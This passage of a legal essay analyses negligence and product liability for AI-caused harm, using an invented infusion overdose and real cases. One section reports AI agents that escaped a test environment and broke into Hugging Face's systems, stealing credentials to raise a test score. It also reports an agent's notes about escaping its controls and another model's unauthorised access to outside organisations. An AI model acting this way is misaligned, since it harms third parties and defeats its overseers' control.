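It might say that the alarm sounded too often. That can be a serious argument, because an alarm doesn't protect patients if everyone ignores it. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. But the usual remedy for too many false alarms is to adjust the limits, so a court would want to know who turned the alarm off, what evidence they had, and what they put in its place. Even a careless decision to turn it off did not cause the overdose in version B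 if the alarm relied on the vision model's reading.

A developer's knowledge of its model's failure rate is more ambiguous evidence of negligence. Every model makes some errors, so knowing the rate does not prove carelessness. Negligence depends on what the developer did about the errors. Suppose tests showed that the language model applied the wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000 orders when it received conflicting documents. If the developer reduced the rate as far as it reasonably could and warned the maker of the dosing software, it would have a fairly strong defence, and the maker would have to explain why it went ahead without a further check. If the developer advertised the model for dosing and did not disclose the rate, the test results would be some of the best evidence against it.

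The developer of a general-purpose model may argue that it could not have foreseen anyone using the model for infusions. That defence weakens once the developer receives reports of wrong doses. It is also weaker for very large products, where rare events affect many people. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million users, that is 630,000 people a week. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, but OpenAI could hardly argue that it did not expect vulnerable users.

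### Employers, agents and the company's own words

Vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for its employees' carelessness. It would cover the pharmacist's negligence in version C, but it doesn't easily cover the language model's error, because a model is not a legal person and can't commit a wrong for which the hospital would be liable. For the same reason, American agency law generally doesn't count a computer program as an agent, meaning someone with authority to act for another.

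Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for inaccuracies that its human writers produce, and excusing it when software writes the same thing would reward it for replacing those writers. Courts have reached similar results without declaring software an employee.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy excluded claims after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages.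 Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have found the correct policy elsewhere on the website, since customers have no reason to check one page against another. The decision applies ordinary negligence, but it doesn't bind other courts.

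In the discrimination case *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, alleges that the software rejected applicants because of race, age and disability. Workday argued that the employment statutes did not cover it because it merely supplied software. In July 2024, a federal judge in California rejected that defence at an early stage. The judge reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically, and the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which made the company, not its software, their agent. The ruling allowed the claim to proceed but did not hold Workday liable, although Hilbert describes the company as having been held liable.

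In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. According to Schneier, Google argued that users could check the information and that people generally know not to trust AI output blindly. The court rejected both defences and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". This reasoning depends on whose statement a summary is, not on how carefully Google built the system. If the ruling stands, a general disclaimer will offer little protection. Schneier reports that in tests earlier that year, the summaries contained mistakes about 10% of the time.

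### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Air Canada meant its chatbot to answer questions about fares, but an AI agent can also pursue an acceptable goal by harmful means that no person chose. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports an allegation that about 700 agents took part, stole credentials and reached parts of Hugging Face's live systems. According to Hilbert, the operator had disabled safety filters to measure the model's raw capability, and the agents broke in to try to score higher on the test. The break-in lasted four and a half days according to Hilbert, and about two and a half according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other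 Equitable Relief*.

A negligence claim against OpenAI would not fail just because nobody ordered its agents to hack. In *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island while their supervisors slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because damage of that kind was the likely result of letting them escape. The offenders' decisions did not break the chain of causation. OpenAI would have an even weaker argument that its agents' actions broke the chain, since the agents are not people.

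It is harder to judge what OpenAI should have foreseen and what it failed to do. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing, used an environment it should have known was exploitable, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents it knew about before July would help to prove that it should have expected the attack.

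*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI objects to being singled out by the suit over a problem that every major lab faces. In a negligence case, similar practices at other labs would be some evidence that OpenAI took reasonable care, but *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a whole industry can fall short of that standard. A problem that every major lab faces is also foreseeable, which would weaken the defence.

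Neither of the two main lawsuits depends on an ordinary negligence claim. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that this law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. LASST also relies on Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January, which bars developers and users of AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and LASST would still have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely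 without merit".

California filed its own suit on 16 November. It claims that OpenAI misled people about its testing and created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. The state wants an injunction, penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits. Both cases are at an early stage in San Francisco Superior Court.

*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue* (2026). Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) describes a wider investigation by the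 Federal Trade Commission, which was preparing to request documents and testimony.

The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and that the Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

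### Whether human intention leaves a gap

Hilbert uses cases like this to argue that someone is always responsible for what an AI system does. A machine-learning system needs an objective before it can learn, and a person has to specify it. People then choose the training data, the setting, the instructions and the supervision. Hilbert arranges these choices in five layers, which fit the infusion example fairly well:

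| Layer | Human choices | Infusion example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What training rewards | The developer decides which answers score well |
| 1. Training and alignment | Data, architecture and feedback | The software maker adds its own dosing examples |
| 2. Deployment | Standing instructions, safeguards and audience | The software tells the model to follow hospital protocols, and the hospital disables the alarm |
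| 3. User interaction | Prompts and other input | The doctor orders a dose, and the nurse enters a weight |
| 4. Continuing duty of care | Monitoring and correction | The pharmacist approves, and the hospital follows up on earlier errors |

At each layer, Hilbert would have a court decide whether the conduct is attributable to the party, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and what share the party should bear. A party can be liable even if nobody intended the particular output. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker chooses the die, though not how it lands, and is responsible for that choice according to what it knew or should have known about the bad outcomes.

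On this view, the intrusion into Hugging Face doesn't break the chain, because the agents' methods served a goal that people had set. Even an AI system that generates another system's training rewards only lengthens the chain. The chain would break only if a system could replace its objectives with ones not derived from any human input, and Hilbert argues that no existing system can.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued the opposite in a 2004 paper on the "responsibility gap". In his view, people can justly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes its behaviour in advance, and an operator who follows the manual controls the rest. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either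 give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

Many current models don't fit this description exactly, because their weights stay fixed after release, but their behaviour remains hard to predict. Matthias and Hilbert disagree mainly over what a person must be able to control. Matthias meant control over the machine's particular actions, whereas Hilbert thinks it is enough to have chosen a foreseeable category of risk. Negligence law is much closer to Hilbert's view. A defendant can be liable without foreseeing exactly what would happen, as in *Hughes*, and releasing a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict may itself be careless.

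But Hilbert's layers establish less than he claims, because they show that people made deliberate choices at every stage, not that any choice was careless. The nurse with the faulty scale also acted deliberately. Hilbert would hold a party liable if the harm was a foreseeable risk of something it chose to operate. A careful hospital also chooses to operate systems with foreseeable risks, so the test, taken literally, would make it pay without fault. Hilbert therefore closes the gap partly by not requiring negligence. He also accepts that fault inside an opaque model can be too hard to prove, and proposes separate remedies for that.

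The lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the same difficulty in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, where he questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders.

 

Even with the alarm on, the invented hospital overdoses one patient a year, and no further precaution is worth its cost. That patient has no claim in negligence, although the hospital took the risk knowingly and benefits from the system.

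Defenders of negligence can reply that it has always left some accidents uncompensated. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI largely resembles traditional products and needs only targeted changes to the law, and Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence for the models on which most current systems run. Juries may also reduce the number of uncompensated accidents. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. That would help injured people, but some careful firms would have to pay.

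Negligence also covers more cases than Hawthorne's doubt might suggest, because not running the system is itself a precaution. If OpenAI could not reliably contain its agents, a court could find that it was careless to test them on machines with any route to the internet. That argument fails against the hospital if its software prevents more overdoses than it causes, because switching the software off would then be careless. To be compensated, the one patient the software still injures each year would need a rule under which having taken care is no defence for the hospital or the developer.

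## Testing whether the AI system was a defective product

Product liability is also called strict liability, but it only partly removes the need to prove negligence. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective. American courts usually judge a design by whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which brings back much of the negligence test. The European test is whether the product is as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

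### The American tests

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Many courts follow the categories in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and not using that design made the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting them made the product not reasonably safe.

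Only the first test is fully strict, and it fits software poorly because every copy is normally identical. A corrupted copy of the vision model would have a manufacturing defect. But if every copy misreads the same label, the system in version B matches its maker's design. The patient could argue that no developer intends a model to read 2 as 1, but courts would probably resist that argument because it would make every wrong answer a manufacturing defect.

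A failure-to-warn claim helps a patient when the manufacturer knew of a weakness that users couldn't see, such as a vision model's tendency to misread labels under glare. The patient still has to show that a warning would have changed what someone did. A warning also doesn't excuse a danger the manufacturer could reasonably have designed out.

Most AI cases are therefore about design, and states differ on how to judge it. Some courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Others consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows either approach under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under its risk-benefit test, if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

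*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a consumer-expectations claim in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed after his suicide. Jurors may have firm views on how a chatbot should treat a distressed teenager, but they are less likely to know how often to expect a dosing model to misread a label, so an infusion case would probably depend on weighing risks against benefits.

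The Restatement also lets a court infer a defect without identifying it, if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes don't fully explain this one. The usual example is a new car whose brakes fail on the first drive.

Two further rules narrow these claims in medicine. American courts mostly treat hospitals as providers of care rather than sellers of the devices they use, so the hospital that disabled the alarm would face a negligence claim instead. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review. Infusion pumps usually reach the market through a less demanding review, so most claims over them can still proceed.

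### Proving a safer design for a model

Developers may argue that the design test doesn't fit generative AI. As the National Law Review explains the argument, no identifiable piece of programming produces a given output, so nobody can point to the part that should have been different. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the patient's expert has to show that another design would have injured fewer people, and can measure that without knowing why the original model made the error.

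The alternative need not be a different model, either. For version C, the expert could propose that the language model only extract the figures, while ordinary code does the arithmetic and holds any dose that differs from the doctor's order. The expert would replay the accident with both designs, and then run both on a large set of past orders that nobody had used to build the alternative. With invented figures, 100,000 orders might give these results:

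| | Software as sold | Alternative design |
|---|---|---|
| Overdoses | 10 | 2 |
| Correct orders wrongly held for review | 200 | 900 |

At $400,000 each, eight fewer overdoses would save $3.2 million. Reviewing 700 more orders at three minutes each would take pharmacists 35 hours. The expert would also have to count that some patients would get their drug late, but the alternative design looks reasonable. The difference in overdoses is unlikely to be due to chance. If the designs were equally safe and the 12 overdoses were independent, two or fewer would occur under the alternative design about 2% of the time.

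The ordinary orders matter because it is easy to invent a design that prevents one known accident. A rule against using 0.2 mg per kilogram would fix version C but underdose the next patient who needed that amount.

The alternative must also have been feasible when the manufacturer sold the product. For version B, the expert could substitute a rival vision model that was on sale at the time. An alternative that required retraining the model would be harder to prove, because the patient would depend on the developer's own experiments and earlier versions. Developers often fix a model soon after an accident, but Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a plaintiff from using a later fix to prove a defect. The plaintiff may use the later fix to show that a fix was feasible, if the manufacturer disputes that.

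This test may not help the one patient a year whom the careful hospital still overdoses. If no safer design is worth its cost, the software has no design defect under the risk-benefit approach, and the patient's claim fails for much the same reason as it would in negligence.

### When bad input is a design problem

Manufacturers often argue that the person who entered the wrong figure caused the accident. American courts generally accept that argument only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), General Motors argued that cars are not intended for collisions. A federal appeals court held that collisions are foreseeable, so a manufacturer has to design for them.

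Entering pounds as kilograms is foreseeable in the same way. In version A, the software's failure to compare the new weight with the earlier one can therefore count as a design defect as well as carelessness.

Foreseeability is more contentious when the input is a conversation. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the plaintiffs in *Raine* claim that harmful use was reasonably foreseeable and that the lack of effective safeguards was a design defect. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to the boy's death. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under the reasoning in *Larsen*, the plaintiffs would need to show only that some users would predictably seek help with violence,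 not that OpenAI could have predicted this attack.

### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

None of these tests applies unless the AI system is a product. American courts have long distinguished tools from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a guide to wild mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court considered charts different because pilots use them much like a compass. Dosing software resembles the chart, while a chatbot can resemble either the chart or the book.

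The leading chatbot ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots that played fictional characters on the Character.AI app. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service rather than a product. In May 2025, the judge let the product claims proceed, taking the mother's factual allegations as true, as courts do at that stage.

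The judge separated the app's content from its design. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas, such as the characters' remarks about sex and suicide, as products. But the mother also complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, offered no way to exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge treated the app as a product so far as her claims arose from those design choices. The boundary between content and design is not very firm, since the judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, and a plaintiff could describe many bad outputs that way.

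The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The argument has come up again in the Florida State University case, where a victim's widow disputes it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

*Garcia* never went to trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January after the parties agreed to settle. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) describes similar agreements in other families' suits. The order that let the design claims proceed decided, for those claims, whether the chatbot was a product, although Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats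 that question as still open at that point. However, the court ruled on untested allegations, and other courts need not follow its decision.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as part of a wider shift in courts' attention from the design of social media platforms to the design of AI systems. The next test may come from the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which coordinates 12 suits against OpenAI. The proceeding's title doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed out a chatbot with a "sycophantic design" (a tendency to agree with users) without adequate safety testing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' motion discussed eight of the cases, five of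 them over deaths.

The issue is also pending in other courts. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in April a federal judge, ruling on timing, refused to pause a strict liability suit while a related state case went ahead. In May, Google asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over another suicide, arguing, according to *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (Law360, 2026), that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are unsuitable for product liability. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced on one day in October.

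### The European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles much of this for the European Union. It replaces the 1985 product liability directive, and Article 4 lists software as a product. It defines a component as any item, tangible or not, that someone builds into a product or connects with it. Both models are therefore components of the dosing software. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or makes it for their own use, so a hospital that built its own dosing software could be one.

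The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Union's directive, add that software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. They also say that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's maker might compare its bad advice to that column, although the chatbot itself is software. This question doesn't arise when the software's error is in a pump rate.

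Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, and it is especially high for life-sustaining medical devices. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and its foreseeable use, which includes lapses of concentration like the nurse's in version A. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

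The article doesn't require the patient to propose a safer design, though national courts may still look for one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so in 2009, in a case about airbags that inflated without a crash. A better product on the market, such as a newer model, is not enough by itself to prove that the older one was defective.

The one patient a year has a better chance of winning under this test. People can reasonably expect dosing software not to double a dose that the doctor ordered correctly. The manufacturer would reply that nobody is entitled to expect perfection, and that its software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Article 7 does not specify how much a good average record should count against a plain failure in one case.

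Article 8 makes the product's manufacturer liable for damage from a defective component that it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. The component's manufacturer is also liable. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim against its importer or authorised representative. The pump's maker would be liable for the dosing software only if it had supplied, authorised or consented to the connection, and merely making a connection technically possible is not consent.

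Article 9 deals with the patient's lack of evidence. Once a claimant has made the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence understandably. The recitals extend disclosure to new documents that the defendant compiles from existing evidence. Running a replay is arguably more than compiling, so a patient may need a court-appointed expert to do it. The article also doesn't cover records that the hospital or a supplier holds if it isn't a defendant, or logs that no longer exist.

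**Article 10** leaves the burden of proof with the patient but provides several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Infusion example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The software maker withholds the label photograph |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | The software lacks logging that the law requires |
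| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | The software doubles a correctly entered order |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | A patient bleeds after the software sets too high a dose of blood thinner |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, causation or both | Nobody can tell whether the model's error or the patient's illness caused the injury |

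The logging presumption will rarely apply at first, because the AI Act's logging duty for products like the pump doesn't begin until August 2028. The last presumption applies most widely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who could prove a causal link only by explaining an AI system's inner workings. The claimant doesn't have to explain why those workings make proof hard.

Under Article 11, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, unless the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This second defence would be difficult for a language model's developer because researchers have long known that models handle conflicting instructions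 unreliably, even if the developer didn't know that its own model would prefer an old protocol to a doctor's order.

### The component maker's defence

Under Article 11, component makers are not liable if they prove that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions its manufacturer gave them. In version C, the language model's developer might point to the dosing software's standing instruction to follow hospital protocols. The software maker chose that instruction when it designed the product, so the design ground fits better. The ground covering manufacturer's instructions fits poorly, because the instruction went to the model, not to its developer. That ground would suit a developer that built a custom model to the software maker's specification.

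The input tests described earlier would be important evidence. The protocol alone led to overdoses in 12 of 100 runs, and the protocol with the instruction led to overdoses in 72. The excess fraction is (0.72 − 0.12) / 0.72 = 0.83, so this accident probably would not have happened without the instruction. But the 12 overdoses without the instruction show that the model also has a weakness of its own. The article has no express rule for a defect that comes from both the instruction and the model, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

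Under American law, a component maker is liable if its component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied both tests to Google. Setzer's mother alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, and that Google supplied computing services essential to the app. The judge found this sufficient for the claim to proceed, but said it would not have been enough for Character.AI to have used similar technology that Google had made public. A developer that merely sells access to a sound model is therefore fairly safe, but it takes on more risk if its engineers help adapt the model for dosing.

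### What the directive leaves out

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, still governs earlier products. An update can bring an older system under the new rules only if it modifies the product substantially, for example by creating a new hazard.

The directive compensates only people, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't qualify by themselves. Jake Moffatt could not have used the directive to recover his airfare, and the job applicants in the Workday case and Hugging Face could not have used it for their losses either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026)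 cites JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any losses. American product liability also generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a state enacts it. A patient in a country that misses the deadline would therefore have to rely on existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive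 as far as possible, or seek damages from the state.

### The three infusions under both systems

The maker of the dosing software is the main defendant in every version.

| | Version A: wrong weight | Version B: misread label | Version C: wrong dose per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| US design claim against the software maker | No comparison with the earlier weight | No check against the pharmacy's stock record | No check against the doctor's order |
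| EU claim against the software maker | The software was unsafe in the face of a foreseeable slip | A defective component made the software unsafe | A defective component or instruction made the software unsafe |
| Claim against a model's developer, in either system | Unlikely | Vision model's developer | Language model's developer, unless the software's design was to blame |
| Software maker's likely reply | The nurse caused the overdose | The pharmacy mislabelled the bag | The hospital supplied an outdated protocol |

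Under the directive, a patient can succeed against the software maker without knowing which model failed, as long as the software as a whole was defective. The same is true of American claims based on consumer expectations or an inferred defect. A risk-benefit claim doesn't formally require the patient to identify the faulty component either, but it is hard to propose a safer design without knowing roughly where the old one failed. To succeed against a model's developer, the patient normally has to link the harm to that model, although the directive's presumptions can help.

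The patient has to show that the product itself was defective. If the pharmacy mislabeled the bag, then the vision model read the label correctly, and the patient would have to argue that the software should have checked the label against the stock record. Under the directive, the hospital's disabled alarm would not reduce what the software maker owes the patient, though it would affect how the hospital and the maker later divide the cost.

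### Whether these rules are enough

There is a good case that the directive is enough for an accident like the infusion. The patient has an obvious defendant, can obtain the defendant's records and doesn't have to explain its models, and a contract term can't defeat the claim. These protections matter more now that the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence easier to prove.

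One objection to the broadest presumption is that the directive doesn't define two of its terms, "likely" and "excessive difficulties". Suppose the photograph is missing, and the remaining evidence suggests a 40% chance that the vision model misread the label and a 60% chance that the pharmacy mislabelled the bag. The patient gets no presumption if "likely" means more likely than not, but if it means a substantial chance, the software maker has to disprove the defect. The recitals imply a lower standard than national law usually requires. In Germany, where judges must normally be convinced of a fact, "more likely than not" would already be lower. In Ireland, it is the ordinary civil standard, so the presumption adds little unless "likely" means something less.

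The phrase "excessive difficulties" is just as open to interpretation. A software maker could argue that a replay makes proof expensive rather than excessively difficult. That argument is fair if the logs are good and the patient can afford the replay, but a small claim might not justify the cost. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules. The Court of Justice can settle such points, but it does so slowly. In 2017, 32 years after the first directive, it was still deciding how far circumstantial evidence could prove that a vaccine had caused multiple sclerosis.

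The uncertainty is more serious for chatbots than for pumps. A replay can show that correcting the dose per kilogram brings the pump back to 3.5 mL an hour. A replay can also show that a redesigned chatbot would have answered a distressed user differently, but it can't show what that person would then have done.

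## Dividing liability among several responsible parties

A court may find that a hospital's negligence, defective dosing software and the patient's own carelessness all contributed to an overdose. It then has to decide how much of the loss each responsible party bears, and who covers the share of a party that can't pay. The rules vary between countries and between American states, and the difference can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to the patient.

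### The victim's own fault

Under comparative fault, a jury (or a judge sitting alone) assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, as a Florida jury did in 2025 for a driver and Tesla. The court then reduces the award by the victim's share. Many states let the jury divide responsibility this way between a careless hospital and the maker of a defective product. Shapley shares can't replace these percentages, because they measure only each party's contribution to the harm, while the percentages also reflect how each party behaved.

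Suppose the overdose costs the patient $1,000,000. To keep the example small, one firm supplied both the language model and the dosing software. The jury divides the fault as follows:

| Party | Conduct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Ignored an instruction to call a nurse if they felt drowsy | 10% |
| Hospital | Switched off the dose alarm | 45% |
| Model supplier | Sold software that doubled the ordered dose | 30% |
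| Pump maker, now insolvent | Let staff disable the alarm without any later reminder | 15% |

Under pure comparative fault, the patient can claim $900,000, and someone 90% at fault could still claim a tenth of their loss. Most states use a modified rule that bars the claim once the victim's share of the fault reaches a threshold. A victim who is half at fault gets nothing under a 50% bar but recovers half under a 51% bar. The patient's share is well below both thresholds.

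A few places keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the victim defeats the claim. Justia's *Comparative & Contributory Negligence in Personal Injury Lawsuits* lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. There, the patient's 10% share of fault would lose them the entire $900,000. Maryland, however, does not allow this defence against a strict product liability claim, so the patient could still pursue the supplier for a defect. South Dakota instead bars any victim whose negligence was more than slight. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, sets out each state's version.

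### When a defendant cannot pay

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The hospital owes $450,000 and the supplier $300,000. The patient loses the pump maker's $150,000 and recovers $750,000.

Joint and several liability lets the patient collect the full $900,000 from any one defendant. The patient would probably choose the hospital, which would then seek contribution from the supplier. The hospital and supplier would still have to settle who covers the pump maker's share. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that American law divides such a shortfall in proportion to fault much more often than equally. Shares of 45 and 30 divide the $150,000 into $90,000 and $60,000.

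Some courts and model laws also make a victim who was at fault bear part of the shortfall. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), a California court approved splitting it two to one between an injured driver who was 20% at fault and a defendant who was 10% at fault. In the infusion case, that method would cost the patient about $18,000.

| Rule | Hospital finally pays | Supplier finally pays | Patient recovers |
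|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $450,000 | $300,000 | **$750,000** |
| Joint and several, defendants share the shortfall | $540,000 | $360,000 | **$900,000** |
| Joint and several, patient shares it too | $529,000 | $353,000 | **$882,000** |
| Any fault by the victim bars the claim | $0 | $0 | **$0** |

Many states compromise by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share of fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. No defendant here reaches it, so the patient would recover $750,000. But if the jury moved six percentage points from the supplier to the hospital, the hospital's share would be 51%, and the patient could demand all $900,000 from it.

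An employee's fault can also push an employer's share over a threshold. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 45% of the fault on an employer and 19% on its employee. The court added the two, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold. A hospital therefore gains nothing by arguing that its pharmacist was mainly to blame.

Supporters of several liability object that joint and several liability can make a defendant with 1% of the fault pay almost everything because it is the only one with money. Opponents reply that someone has to bear the risk of insolvency, and a careless defendant has a weaker claim to be spared than the person it injured. This reply is convincing for the hospital, whose disabled alarm was a but-for cause of the whole overdose. It is less convincing for a firm whose small mistake merely added to a much larger one. Several liability also gives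 defendants a reason to blame whoever is bankrupt. Each percentage point of fault that the supplier shifts to the bankrupt pump maker costs the patient $10,000.

### The European rule

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the product liability directive discussed above, imposes joint and several liability. Under Article 12, if two or more firms are liable under the directive for the same damage, the injured person can claim all of it from any of them. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage doesn't reduce what a liable firm owes, but the injured person's own fault may reduce or eliminate it.

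Under the recitals published by the Council of the European Union, a manufacturer whose product has a security weakness remains fully liable when a hacker exploits it. But the court may reduce the award if the injured person carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

With the same figures in euros, if the court deducted 10% for the patient's carelessness, the supplier would owe the patient €900,000, which includes the hospital's 45% share.

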